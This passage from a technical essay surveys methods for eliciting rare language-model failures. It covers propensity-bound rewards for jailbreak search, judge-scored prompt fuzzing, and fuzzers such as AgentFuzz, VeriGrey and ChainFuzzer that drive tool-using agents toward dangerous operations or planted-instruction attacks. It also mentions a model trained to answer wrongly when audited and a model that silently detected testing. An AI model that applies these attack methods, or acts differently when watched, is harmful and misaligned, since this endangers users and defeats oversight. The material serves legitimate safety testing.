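How much the bound loses depends on how well the helper matches the model. A reader's comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* offers a mild example, in which the behavior is insulting the user with "You are a numbskull" or "You are a buffoon". Suppose the tested model writes the first with a probability of 1 in a million and the second with 1 in 10,000, for a total of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. Three different helpers would give these bounds:

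| Helper's share of "numbskull" | Helper's share of "buffoon" | Lower bound on P |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 99% | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first helper misses "buffoon", and its bound is about 100 times too low. The third uses the two words in almost the same proportions as the model, and its bound is nearly exact. *Iterative Self-Incentivization Empowers Large Language Models as Agentic Searchers* (2025) derives the same kind of bound for a different purpose, with any nonnegative score r(y) in place of the yes-or-no verdict. That bound is exact only if the helper's probabilities are proportional to r(y) · p(y | x).

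The reader's comment was about a method that extrapolates from a mixture of two models. With that method, a helper fixed on "numbskull" would produce a false estimate. A lower bound from the same helper would be just as far from the true value, but it would still be a valid bound. A loose bound can still distort a ranking of prompts, since one prompt may score higher only because the helper matches the model better on it.

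In 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce turned this idea into a reward for training models that write prompts. The measure, called the propensity bound (PRBO), is a lower bound on how often and how much responses satisfy a criterion written in ordinary language, according to Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. Transluce tested models including Llama 3.1 and 4 and Qwen 2.5. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explains that sampling from a separate model smooths the reward, which would otherwise be sparse for rare behaviors.

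The "how much" comes from a judge's score S, which replaces the assumption that every helper response is acceptable. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the reward for one helper response as

λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x),

with S running from −100 for complete failure to 0 for complete success. By the same use of Jensen's inequality, the average of this reward is a lower bound on log E_p[e^(λS)]. With λ = 1.1, a response ten points short of perfect adds only about 1/60,000 as much to that expectation as a perfect one. The bounded quantity is therefore close to the plain probability of success, but the reward itself still separates a score of −90 from one of −60.

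The weight λ is hard to choose. Suppose the helper succeeds on one prompt with a 500-token response (S = 0), and the tested model gives each token a log-probability 0.2 lower than the helper does. The reward is −100. On another prompt, the helper fails completely with a response that both models find equally likely, so the reward is −100λ. The failure then gets a higher reward than the success if λ is 0.9 (−90) and a lower one if λ is 1.1 (−110). But a very large λ makes log p(y | x), the only part of the reward that depends on the tested model, negligible by comparison.

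In one test of several weights, *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* reports a success rate of about 20% at λ = 1.1, none at 0.9 and under 1% at 1.3. That was with a second version of the reward, which also draws a response yₚ from the tested model itself:

max{λS(x, y_q) + log p(y_q | x) − log q(y_q | x), λS(x, yₚ)} − log 2.

The helper's response y_q provides guidance while the tested model never succeeds, and the model's own responses replace it once they score well. Subtracting log 2 keeps the average a lower bound, because both terms are logarithms of valid estimates of the same quantity and the mean of two such estimates is at least half the larger one. The original version, without the second response, failed at every weight in that test.

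Each reward also depends on which response the helper happened to write, so two prompts can get different rewards by chance. If the helper doesn't need to see the prompt, the tester can sample one set of responses and use it to score every prompt.

### Scores for the response itself

A tester who can't see the model's token probabilities can still score its text. One option is to use the judge's probability for the wanted answer, as in Li and colleagues' rubrics. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.02 that one response gives the false explanation of blue veins and 0.2 that another does, the second scores higher, although both would fail a yes-or-no test. This method requires token probabilities from the judge but only text from the tested model.

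The judge may be unsure for reasons unrelated to the model's next step. A response that mentions a common belief about deoxygenated blood and then corrects it might well score 0.2. A search that builds on that response may find increasingly ambiguous responses but never one that makes the false claim.

Searches also find a judge's mistakes more often than ordinary use would, because they select for high scores. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search in *WeirdChat* to collect more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in open-weight models. They found that the search often exploited gaps in a rubric, especially when the behavior was hard to elicit. For example, one early judge for harmful advice counted a suggestion to put ice on the skin as harmful.

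Their remedy was a rubric of yes-or-no questions. A person labeled conversations from the search. Where the judge disagreed with those labels, a language model agent revised the rubric until the two matched consistently. This makes the verdict more trustworthy but doesn't by itself show which failed attempts came close. A tester could count how many questions a response passes, and the count would work like the intermediate conditions that Locus adds to a program. That helps only if passing one question makes it easier to find a prompt that passes the next.

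The judge may also give different scores to the same prompt and response. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* set its judge's temperature to 0 to make scores repeatable, but they still varied between calls. According to the paper, the services running the judge probably ignored the setting. With a judge like that, a tester needs to average several scores for each prompt before a small difference between two prompts means much.

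Some behaviors don't need a judge for partial credit because the tester can count something. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for runaway output. One of their scores is the number of tokens in the response. The other measures repetition:

r = 1 − D₂ · D₃ · D₄,

where D₂ is the share of distinct pairs among all pairs of neighboring tokens, and D₃ and D₄ are the same for runs of three and four. If each word is one token, "red blue red blue red blue red blue" contains seven pairs, six triples and five runs of four, with only two distinct ones of each kind. Its score is 1 − (2/7)(2/6)(2/5), or 0.96. Eight different words would score 0.

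RareTrap, a method from Eshra and colleagues, needs only prompts and responses. It generates a batch of prompts, keeps those with the highest scores, and makes small random changes to them. It accepts a changed prompt only if the response scores at least as high as the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. RareTrap elicited severe runaway output with as few as 200 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues tested it on ten open-weight models, and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for output length only.

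The length thresholds mark partial progress toward an endless response, as nested if-statements do toward the input "bad!", provided that moderately long responses are a step toward endless ones. They may not be. A request for a detailed essay produces a long response that ends normally, and making the essay longer may never cause a model to get stuck in a loop. The repetition score distinguishes essays from loops better than length does, although a song with a refrain would also raise it. Neither kind of score works for an irrelevant tool call, because a response either contains the call or doesn't. If token probabilities are available, the probability of the token that opens a tool call is a more useful score.

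### Activations as the target

All of these measures are based on what the model writes or might write. Its activations could show progress earlier, just as reaching line 10 of the small program is progress even though nothing has crashed yet. To use activations, the tester needs the model's weights and has to know which activations matter.

Neuron coverage counts active units regardless of what they respond to. A more targeted approach is to measure how far each token's activation vector extends along a chosen direction. Sparse autoencoders provide candidate directions. They are small networks that learn to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large catalog. Each direction is called a feature and ideally represents a single concept.

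Graham and colleagues selected 205 such features from two open-weight models and searched for fluent prompts that activate them strongly. Their search swaps one token at a time and adds a reward for text to which the model assigns high probability. The best version also periodically holds the most strongly activating tokens in place and uses a second model to fill in most of the rest. Among prompts within a set range of fluency, this version produced higher activations than GPT-4o's prompts on 98.6% of the features, even though GPT-4o was given a description of each feature and its strongest known examples. It also produced higher activations than those examples, which came from a large text collection, on 96.9% of the features, but it outperformed the plain version of the search on only 60%.

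Graham and colleagues measured fluency by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability per token, and accepted values from 3 to 9. This measure agreed with human ratings on a sample of the prompts, with a correlation of 0.94. But if the logarithms are natural, a value of 9 means a typical token probability of about 1 in 8,000, so the range includes some odd text. Graham and colleagues judged the results not fluent enough for practical safety work.

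A strong activation also doesn't guarantee that the search has found the concept the tester had in mind. One feature had a misleading published description and responded mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o relied on the description and failed to find prompts that activated the feature, while the search, which used only the activation, succeeded. The search can therefore help correct labels, but a tester who had picked this feature for its label would have searched for the wrong concept. Even a correctly labeled feature may have little influence on the behavior.

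Targeting the right direction in a model's activations can greatly improve the search. Graham and colleagues trained another model to answer wrongly if the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. Searching for wrong answers never led to prompts resembling this trigger. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction separating the model's activations on audit prompts from those on other prompts. When the search targeted that direction, it produced inputs much closer to the trigger, and these elicited wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, so the method can help testers find more such prompts only if they already have some.

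Some newer tools describe activations without such examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but did not write this. Activations can therefore contain signs of a behavior's cause that a judge who sees only the response would not find.

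Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. One reason is a concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. A search would need more reliable readings than a monitor does, because it would keep whichever prompts raise the reading, including those on which the reading is wrong.

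### Small edits and large jumps

Step-by-step search works best when small changes to a prompt usually make small changes to its score. But the smallest possible change to a prompt is one token, and the score can be very flat across such changes, as it was with the two-word passwords. At the other extreme, Graham and colleagues found that a single token was sometimes enough to trigger a hostile sentence in a model trained to write one when the prompt contained news headlines from 2023.

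The searches for strong activations often stopped at prompts that no single token swap would improve, though better prompts existed several swaps away. Restarting from random prompts didn't fix this. Having a language model rewrite the prompt every 50 rounds helped somewhat, presumably because rewriting changes many tokens at once. Search with rewriting beat plain search on 57% of the features and lost on 38%.

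RareTrap makes small changes to a list of numbers, and a fixed rule converts the list into tokens by choosing the nearest token for each position. The prompt still changes in jumps, because a small change to the numbers either leaves it unchanged or replaces whole tokens. A single change can replace several tokens because the same numbers determine every position. The method works despite this, which suggests that neighboring prompts have related response lengths often enough to be useful.

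Gradients can be erratic inside the model too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers by averaging gradients over many token positions. The gradients at some positions were noisy enough to spoil the average. The improved version groups similar activations, and most of its benefit comes from discarding the groups that produce poor readings.

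CHIVE, a system from Anthropic's Fellows Program, directly measures how prompt edits affect behavior. It finds an unexpected behavior, edits the prompt to test possible explanations, and measures each edit over 30 responses. That sample is large enough to detect an edit that raises a behavior's rate from 20% to 80%, but far too small for rare behaviors. If an edit raised the rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, there would be about a 72% chance of seeing no examples in 30 responses to the original prompt and 30 to the edited one.

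The project also tested whether reading activations helps predict what an edit will do, which a search would need. Agents with activation-reading tools predicted the outcomes no better than agents that only read the conversation. Training on the outcomes worked better. Models that learned to predict how edits change their own behavior could also do so in settings outside their training data. Such a predictor could rank edits before the tester generates any responses, as DeepGo's networks do for changes to a program's input. But it would have to learn from edits whose effects are large enough to detect in 30 responses, and most early steps toward a rare behavior have smaller effects.

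## Do seed pools, coverage and scheduling work on prompts?

The greybox loop is easy to run on prompts because it needs only a way to change inputs, a way to choose among them and a rule for which ones to keep. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the loop to look for factual errors. It makes random edits to questions, gives them to a model and records the prompts that lead to wrong answers. Any other prompt that increases coverage inside the model becomes a new seed. Many published prompt fuzzers use similar loops to get past a model's refusals, but the loop works the same way for factual errors, runaway output and unsafe tool calls.

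### Random edits and rewrites

AFL flips bits and changes bytes. The nearest equivalent for a prompt is to replace, insert or delete a random token. With Llama 3's vocabulary, replacing one token in a 20-token prompt can produce 20 × 128,255, or about 2.6 million, different prompts. Most of them are nonsense, such as "Name the capital of semicolon". A program that reads files usually rejects a broken one almost at once, but a language model responds even to nonsense prompts, so testing each one takes a full run.

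Random edits do suit some targets. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "medicine" to "medicwne" in one question changes the classifier's output from "not equivalent" to "equivalent", although any reader can see that the meaning is the same as before.

A test like this is valid only if the edit doesn't change the correct answer. Ren and colleagues avoided swapping words because a swap can change a sentence's meaning. For example, swapping "dog" and "cat" in "The dog chased the cat" makes the cat the pursuer. Xie and colleagues do swap words, and they also delete words at random. Deleting "never" from "Which of these teams has never won the cup?" reverses the question. Some of the factual errors they count may therefore be good answers to a changed question, unless the judge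 accounted for the new wording.

The alternative is to have a second language model rewrite the prompt. It can change the topic or the task in one step and still produce readable text. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriGrey* that AI agents would reject prompts if random edits broke their grammar or meaning. In their fuzzer, a language model makes every change after seeing the earlier prompt and what the agent did in response. AFL's mutations, by contrast, ignore the result of the previous attempt.

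Rewriting also narrows the search. A random swap is equally likely to produce any of the 2.6 million neighbors, but nearly all of them have a negligible chance of coming from a rewriting model because they aren't text it would normally write. A model asked to rephrase a question about medicine would hardly ever write "medicwne". If a behavior depends on a typo or a meaningless string, a search that only rewrites will probably miss it. A fuzzer can use both kinds of change, as Graham and colleagues did by adding a rewrite after every 50 rounds of token swaps. It could also learn which kind is producing useful prompts, as MOPT does for AFL's mutations.

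### Choosing a seed as a bandit problem

The next decision is which prompt to change. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each seed is a machine, and each change to it is a pull. Suppose the reward is 1 if the changed prompt is good enough to join the pool and 0 if it isn't. Always choosing the seed with the best record risks missing a better one whose first few changes happened to fail.

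A common solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each seed's success rate:

score = success rate + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the fuzzer has changed this seed and N is the total for all seeds. Here are three seeds after 100 changes:

| Seed | Changes | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
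| B | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.06 |

The rule picks C, which has the worst record, because ten attempts are weak evidence. If the next five changes to C also fail, its score drops to 0.854 and the rule picks B, which scores 0.857. AFLGo's annealing schedule also shifts from exploring to exploiting, but it shifts as time passes, whereas this rule shifts according to how much evidence the fuzzer has about each seed. Wang, Siu and colleagues' *AGENTVIGIL* chooses seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, a related way of balancing exploring and exploiting.

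The rule helps less when the budget is small. Zhang and colleagues allow 100 runs per search. If ten seeds have had ten runs each, every seed has a bonus of 0.96, which is larger than most differences in success rate, so the rule picks seeds almost in rotation. A tester can shrink the bonus, but then a few lucky early results may determine which seeds get chosen for the rest of the search. A seed's chance of success also falls once the fuzzer has tried its easy improvements, and every new seed starts with no results to judge it by.

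AFL prioritizes seeds that run quickly, but for some targets this priority should be reversed. In a search for runaway output, slow seeds are more promising, though they also take more compute. A response that runs to a limit of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 times as much compute to generate as one of 200 tokens.

### Neuron coverage

A fuzzer that keeps prompts for reaching something new needs a definition of "new". Neuron coverage, in its simplest form, is the share of a network's units whose activation has exceeded a threshold t for at least one test input:

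coverage = (number of units that exceeded t at least once) / (number of all units).

With four units and a threshold of 0.75, a prompt that gives the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 activates two units, so coverage is 50%. A second prompt gives 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, which activates the third unit and raises coverage to 75%. A third prompt gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It activates no new units, so the fuzzer discards it, although no earlier prompt had activated the first, third and fourth units together.

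Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Ren and colleagues found that 5,000 ordinary texts covered every unit of BERT, an early language model from Google, at a threshold of 0.25, which would have left a fuzzer no new units to cover. At a threshold of 0.75, the same texts covered 83% of the units.

Ren and colleagues compared seven criteria. Besides the simple one, they tested one that divides each unit's usual range into sections and counts the sections reached, and two that count units pushed outside the range seen in training data. The other three measure how units vary together or influence each other. The paper reports five models and four tasks in its introduction but six of each in its description of the setup. The models range from 12 million to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

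In their main experiment, Ren and colleagues tested whether errors raise coverage more than harmless variation does. They took texts that a model had classified correctly and made two sets of altered copies, one with harmless noise that left the model's answers correct and one with changes that made the model wrong. Adding the error-causing texts raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding the noisy ones. On one of the criteria based on unusual values, for example, the noisy texts raised the coverage of GPT-style models by 0.216 and the error-causing texts raised it by 0.221. More than half of the differences that they could test were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real. But it is so small that a fuzzer that rewards new coverage would keep harmless variations almost as readily as errors.

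Coverage did a little better as a guide for fuzzing. From 1,000 starting texts, Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 new ones by random edits, and 1,589 of these caused a wrong classification. The number was 1,604 when they used the simple criterion to choose which texts to build on, and 2,045 when they used three criteria together. The difference between 1,589 and 2,045 matches the gain of 4.56 percentage points in the paper's abstract, not the 3.35% in its introduction.

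The guided search found 2,045 errors, 29% more than the unguided search's 1,589. At its original success rate, the unguided search would have found as many by generating about 12,900 texts instead of 10,000. Measuring coverage therefore saves time only if it adds less than 29% to the time each text takes. Ren and colleagues report 265 seconds for the search with three criteria but no time for the unguided one, so their results don't show whether measuring coverage saved time.

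Neuron coverage criteria measure variety fairly well. On classification tasks, their values were higher for a varied set of texts than for sets of near-copies in 26 of 33 comparisons, and higher for texts from two categories than for texts from one in nearly all cases. This is useful for checking a collection of tests, but a prompt can differ from all the others without being any closer to the target behavior.

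Xie and colleagues argue that language models need criteria of their own. A model runs once for every token it writes, and a unit that becomes active for one token may be quiet for the next. Ren and colleagues averaged each unit's activations over all the tokens in a text, which hides this. Xie and colleagues propose nine criteria:

- Four describe the output of each attention head, a component that combines information from different tokens. They divide the possible values of its mean, variance and two measures of shape into sections and count the sections reached.
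- Three count active units. One requires a unit to exceed the threshold at any single step, another at more than a set number of steps, and the third counts the most active units in each layer.
- Two track how sure the model is of its next token. A prompt can increase this coverage by making the model unusually hesitant at some point in its response.

In searches for factual errors and toxic text, the fuzzer did better when it used these criteria to decide which prompts to keep than when it chose at random. On one set of factual questions, 86% of test prompts led to an error in Llama 2 7B with the single-step criterion, compared with 60% with random choice. Averaged over all criteria and datasets, the advantage over the comparison methods was 19 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 6 for Vicuna.

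It is hard to see how the single-step criterion could have guided the search so well. In another experiment by Xie and colleagues, 1,000 prompts derived from a single category of questions covered 91% of the units, and prompts from all categories covered 99.6%, which left few units for a new prompt to cover. They also didn't compare error-causing prompts with equally unusual harmless ones, so their criteria may mostly select for novelty too.

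### Archives of behaviors

If coverage measures variety, a tester can search for variety directly. Quality-diversity search, a method from evolutionary computing, replaces the single seed pool with an archive that has one cell for each category of behavior. In a search for factual errors, each category might combine the subject of the false claim (history, science, sport or geography) with the kind of mistake (a wrong date, person or place), which gives 4 × 3 = 12 cells.

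The fuzzer picks a filled cell, changes its prompt and runs the model on the result. A judge scores the response and assigns it to a cell. If that cell is empty or holds a prompt with a lower score, the fuzzer stores the new prompt there. Suppose a prompt leads to a hesitant claim about the date of a scientific discovery, and the judge scores it 0.3. If the cell for science and dates is empty, the fuzzer keeps the prompt, even if ten history prompts score 0.8. A pool that kept only the ten best prompts would discard it.

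Coverage is now the share of cells filled, and the tester can see what the search has found. The archive can also help with a single target, because a prompt that elicits a wrong date in history may need only one rewrite to elicit a wrong date in science. Wen and colleagues similarly found that, in software, the parent of a crashing input was seldom the seed closest to the target.

The tester has to choose the categories in advance, though, and any behavior outside them goes undetected. The number of cells also grows quickly. Three attributes with ten values each give 1,000 cells, and most would stay empty in a search with a few thousand runs.

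An unreliable judge also inflates the recorded scores, because each cell keeps the prompt with the highest score. If 100 prompts with a true score of 0.5 are candidates for one cell, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the prompt kept will typically have a recorded score of about 0.75. A better prompt, with a true score of 0.6, would then usually fail to replace it. Periodically rescoring the cell's current prompt reduces this effect.

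### Agents that call tools

An agent is an ordinary program wrapped around a language model. The program passes the user's request to the model, reads which tool the model chose, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The program has lines, branches and a call graph, so a tester can choose a location in it as the target, as a user of AFLGo would.

In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe AgentFuzz, a directed fuzzer they built for this kind of target. The fuzzer looks for places where text from a prompt can reach a dangerous operation, such as one that runs text as code.

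1. It finds the dangerous operations in the agent's code and traces the chains of function calls that lead to them.
2. A language model reads the function names in each chain and writes a request that should make the agent use them. If a function named "calculator" leads to the operation, the request might ask for the value of 3 × (4 + 5).
3. The fuzzer sends the request to the agent and records which functions ran. It then scores the prompt and picks the best one in the pool to change.
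4. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model rewrites the request. If it chose the right tool but failed a condition in the tool's code, a constraint solver computes a value that meets the condition, and the fuzzer copies this value into the prompt.

The fuzzer finds the right place in the prompt by looking for the longest piece of text that the prompt shares with the value the tool received. RedQueen relied on the same kind of match between input and memory. This approach often works for prompts because models tend to pass names, numbers and quoted text to tools unchanged.

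The score in step 3 combines three things:

F = 0.5 · S + 0.5 / x − P.

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how similar in meaning the functions that ran are to the ones that lead to the target. The distance x is the smallest number of steps in the control-flow graph from any function that ran to the target. The penalty P grows by 0.2 each time the fuzzer picks the seed and by 0.1 each time it picks any seed for the same chain.

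Meaning counts for far more than distance in this formula. A perfect rating adds 5 points, while being one step from the target adds half a point. The penalty stops the fuzzer from staying with one seed. Suppose two seeds for different chains have ratings of 8 and 5 and are otherwise equal. The first leads by 1.5 points and loses 0.3 each time it is chosen, so the two are level after five choices.

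Distance is a poor guide here because agents usually choose tools through indirect calls, and the graph has no arrow for many of these. A prompt that triggers the wrong tool therefore often has no defined distance to the target, but the tool's purpose can still indicate how close the prompt came. For example, if the target is in a document search that checks permissions, a prompt that made the agent use the ordinary document search came closer than one that made it search the web.

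Liu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 flaws. They then removed parts of the fuzzer one at a time:

| Version of AgentFuzz | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Complete | 34 |
| Distance but no rating of meaning | 27 |
| Random choice of seeds | 26 |
| No changes to the starting prompts | 25 |
| Standard starting prompts instead of ones written for each chain | 19 |

Well-written starting prompts found 25 of the flaws without any fuzzing loop. A loop that changed randomly chosen prompts added only one, and choosing the prompts by distance added two. The loop was clearly worthwhile only with the complete score. Liu and colleagues give a single count for each version, so the differences of one or two flaws may be chance, but the gap between 19 and 34 probably isn't.

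Runaway behavior is also easier to locate in an agent than in a model, because an agent's code has particular places where a limit is missing, while no particular part of a model's weights corresponds to "write too much". *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, analyzes how an agent's code manages its resources. Its directed greybox fuzzer then has a language model write requests that push the agent toward excessive resource use. The fuzzer found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

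### Sequences of tool calls as coverage

Ordinary branch coverage is misleading for agents. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent may run the same code when it reads a file and when it overwrites one. The two actions differ in which tool the model chose, so their fuzzer, VeriGrey, records the sequence of tool calls and keeps any prompt that leads to a new sequence.

A seed's energy, the number of changes it gets, depends on how new its sequence of tools is. It gets one change for a new tool, one for a new step from one tool to another, and one if the whole sequence is new. Suppose the earlier runs were "search, read" and "read, search". A run of "search, write" gets all three changes. A run of "search, read, search" gets only one, for the new sequence, because its tools and both of its steps have appeared before.

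AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging agents. It plants instructions in the data an agent reads and checks whether the agent then does something its user never asked for. With GPT-4.1 and at most 100 runs per search, VeriGrey succeeded on 70.7% of the planted tasks, compared with 59.6% when it ran without feedback from tool calls.

Feedback mattered most on the hard tasks, where success fell by half without it, from 43.3% to 21.6%. These tasks usually take more steps, and each new tool call can count as partial progress, like each correct letter of "bad!" in the toy program. Rewriting quality mattered even more. Overall success fell to 44.0% when the rewriting model was given less specific instructions.

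This coverage is less reliable than branch coverage for two reasons. First, VeriGrey logs the arguments of each call as well as the tool's name. If two calls with different file names count as different, almost every run looks new, which is the same problem as with activations. Second, the model may choose different tools when given the same prompt again. A new sequence of calls may therefore be due to chance, and the fuzzer could assign energy to a prompt that never produces that sequence again.

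*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of tools as targets. The fuzzer starts from a risky tool and works backward to the tools that could supply its input. For example, a tool that runs scripts may get a script from a tool that writes files. That tool may get its text from a download tool, which may get the address from a web search. The fuzzer found 2,388 candidate sequences across 998 tools in 20 agents. Wu and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 91.5% of its sequences were correct.

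The fuzzer then gives the agent a task that should make it follow the sequence, and compares the actual calls with the intended ones. If the agent departs from the sequence, the fuzzer identifies where and why, for example because a file didn't exist, and revises the prompt. These revisions increased the share of sequences the agent carried out, from 27% to 95%. Of the 365 flaws that Wu and colleagues confirmed, 302 involved more than one tool, so tests of single tools would have missed them.

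This is the closest that fuzzing with prompts comes to directed fuzzing of software, but the similarity doesn't extend to what happens inside the model. The record of tool calls shows which tool the model called, but not how close it came to calling another. If the target behavior is a single irrelevant call, every failed attempt looks the same.

### What a run costs

A fuzzer that runs a small program 3,000 times a second makes about 260 million runs a day. A tester who gets ten responses a second from a language model gets 864,000 a day, or 300 times fewer. Intuitively, guidance should help more when a tester gets fewer runs.

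A simple calculation supports this. Let r be the cost of a run and g the extra cost of guiding it. If guidance cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of k, it saves effort overall when

g < (k − 1) · r.

Guidance that halves the number of runs saves time only if it adds less than a third of a millisecond to each run of the program, or less than a tenth of a second to each model response. A 50-millisecond measurement would make each program run take about 150 times as long, but each response only 1.5 times as long. The undirected search that guidance must outperform is much slower for prompts than it was for LibAFLGo, where the baseline was a very fast fuzzer.

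Much of the guidance for prompts, however, comes from other language models, whose calls also take a lot of compute. If a rewrite takes as much compute as a response, rewriting saves compute only if it cuts the number of responses by more than half. Liu and colleagues used an average of 690,000 tokens per agent, or roughly 400,000 for each flaw found. Wu and colleagues report 3.02 flaws per million tokens, or about 330,000 tokens per flaw.

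Expensive guidance can also be worthwhile when each run of the target costs little. *PBFuzz* (2025) describes a language model agent that finds inputs that trigger known vulnerabilities in software. The agent took a median of 339 seconds, compared with 8,680 for AFL++, and cost an average of $1.83 per vulnerability. Renting a processor core for AFL++'s 2.4 hours would probably cost less, so the agent saved time rather than money. It succeeded because its guesses were good, and more expensive runs would not improve poor guesses.

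Slow runs also make it harder to find out whether guidance works. Suppose a behavior appears in 1 of 100,000 responses, and guidance improves that rate by 29%, the gain Ren and colleagues got from neuron coverage. In a day, the tester would see about 9 cases without guidance and 11 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. At the speed of the software fuzzer, the counts would be about 2,600 and 3,300, and the improvement would be clear.

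## What can take the place of constraint solving in token space?

The prompt fuzzers described so far all guess at inputs, whereas in software a constraint solver can sometimes compute the input instead. AgentFuzz uses a solver on prompts, but only for conditions in the code of an agent's tools. To find a prompt that makes the model itself write a chosen string, a solver would have to work backward through the transformer.

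### Formal verification of transformers

The field of formal verification builds solvers for neural networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that a verifier tries to prove that a property of the output holds for every input in some region. In practice, it looks for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If the property is that a model never writes "over the lazy dog", a counterexample is the prompt a tester wants. A proof that no counterexample exists would be just as useful, because a failed search can't show that none exists.

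Even simple networks are hard to verify. Many contain ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Each unit works like an if-statement, so a network with six layers of 256 units has 1,536 branches and up to 2¹⁵³⁶ paths. Verifying such networks is NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that it is also NP-complete to decide whether some prompt of limited length, placed before a given question, makes a given transformer produce a wanted answer. The problem remains NP-complete with greedy decoding.

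These results are about worst cases. Yu and colleagues' proof builds a special transformer that encodes a logic puzzle, and a trained model may be easier. Solvers can solve many software problems that are at least as hard, because the formula for one path through a program is often short. The formula for a transformer is enormous. Llama 3.1 8B performs more than seven billion multiplications for each token, and every layer runs on every token, so a solver can't skip any layer.

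Most verifiers therefore compute bounds instead of exact values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example of how bounds become too loose. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds y₁ and y₂. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. But a method that records only the range of each value adds the ranges of y₁ and y₂, which are both −2 to 2, and gets a range of −4 to 4.

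This error grows from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the range method in parts of networks that recognize handwritten digits, the bounds moved by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by at least 750 in a six-layer one. Tighter methods track how each value depends on the original input. They can also split the region into smaller ones until they reach a definite answer, but this takes exponential time in the worst case. Memory also runs out quickly. Bounding the output of a network with about a billion weights in a single hidden layer took 27 gigabytes.

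Transformers add two difficulties, according to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. An exact method exists for transformers that replace softmax with another function, but it scales less well.

Verifiers can complete proofs only for small models and small regions. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof for an image classifier. The most common property to prove is local robustness, which means the classification is the same for every input within a short distance of one example. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends proofs about attention to models on the scale of BERT-tiny, with about four million parameters, and GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million. For example,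 such a proof can show that an attention head gives its highest score to the same token everywhere in a region around an input.

Researchers are still working on verifying single components of transformers, as in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) and *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), which computes exact bounds for softmax when the ranges of its scores are known. *Vertex-Softmax* also notes that guarantees for large language models apply to a filter around the model, a distribution of prompts or a record of the model's actions, and not to everything the transformer could compute. No verifier can take a current language model and a target string and either return a prompt that produces the string or prove that there isn't one.

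### Gradient-guided token replacement

Instead of using a constraint solver, a tester can use gradients to estimate which change to a transformer's input would help. This takes little compute. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table. Everything after that step is smooth, so the tester can compute the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to each embedding. The gradient shows how the log-probability would change if the embedding moved slightly in any direction.

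A token can't move slightly, but the tester can treat a replacement as if it were a small move. If eᵥ is the embedding of token v, the estimated gain from putting v at position i is

gain(i, v) ≈ (eᵥ − e_xᵢ) · ∇ᵢ log p(y | x),

where e_xᵢ is the embedding of the current token and ∇ᵢ is the gradient at its position. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0.5, −1). The exact gains in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical:

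| Candidate | Embedding | Move | Estimated gain | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | (1, −2) | (0, −2) | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| C | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.7 |

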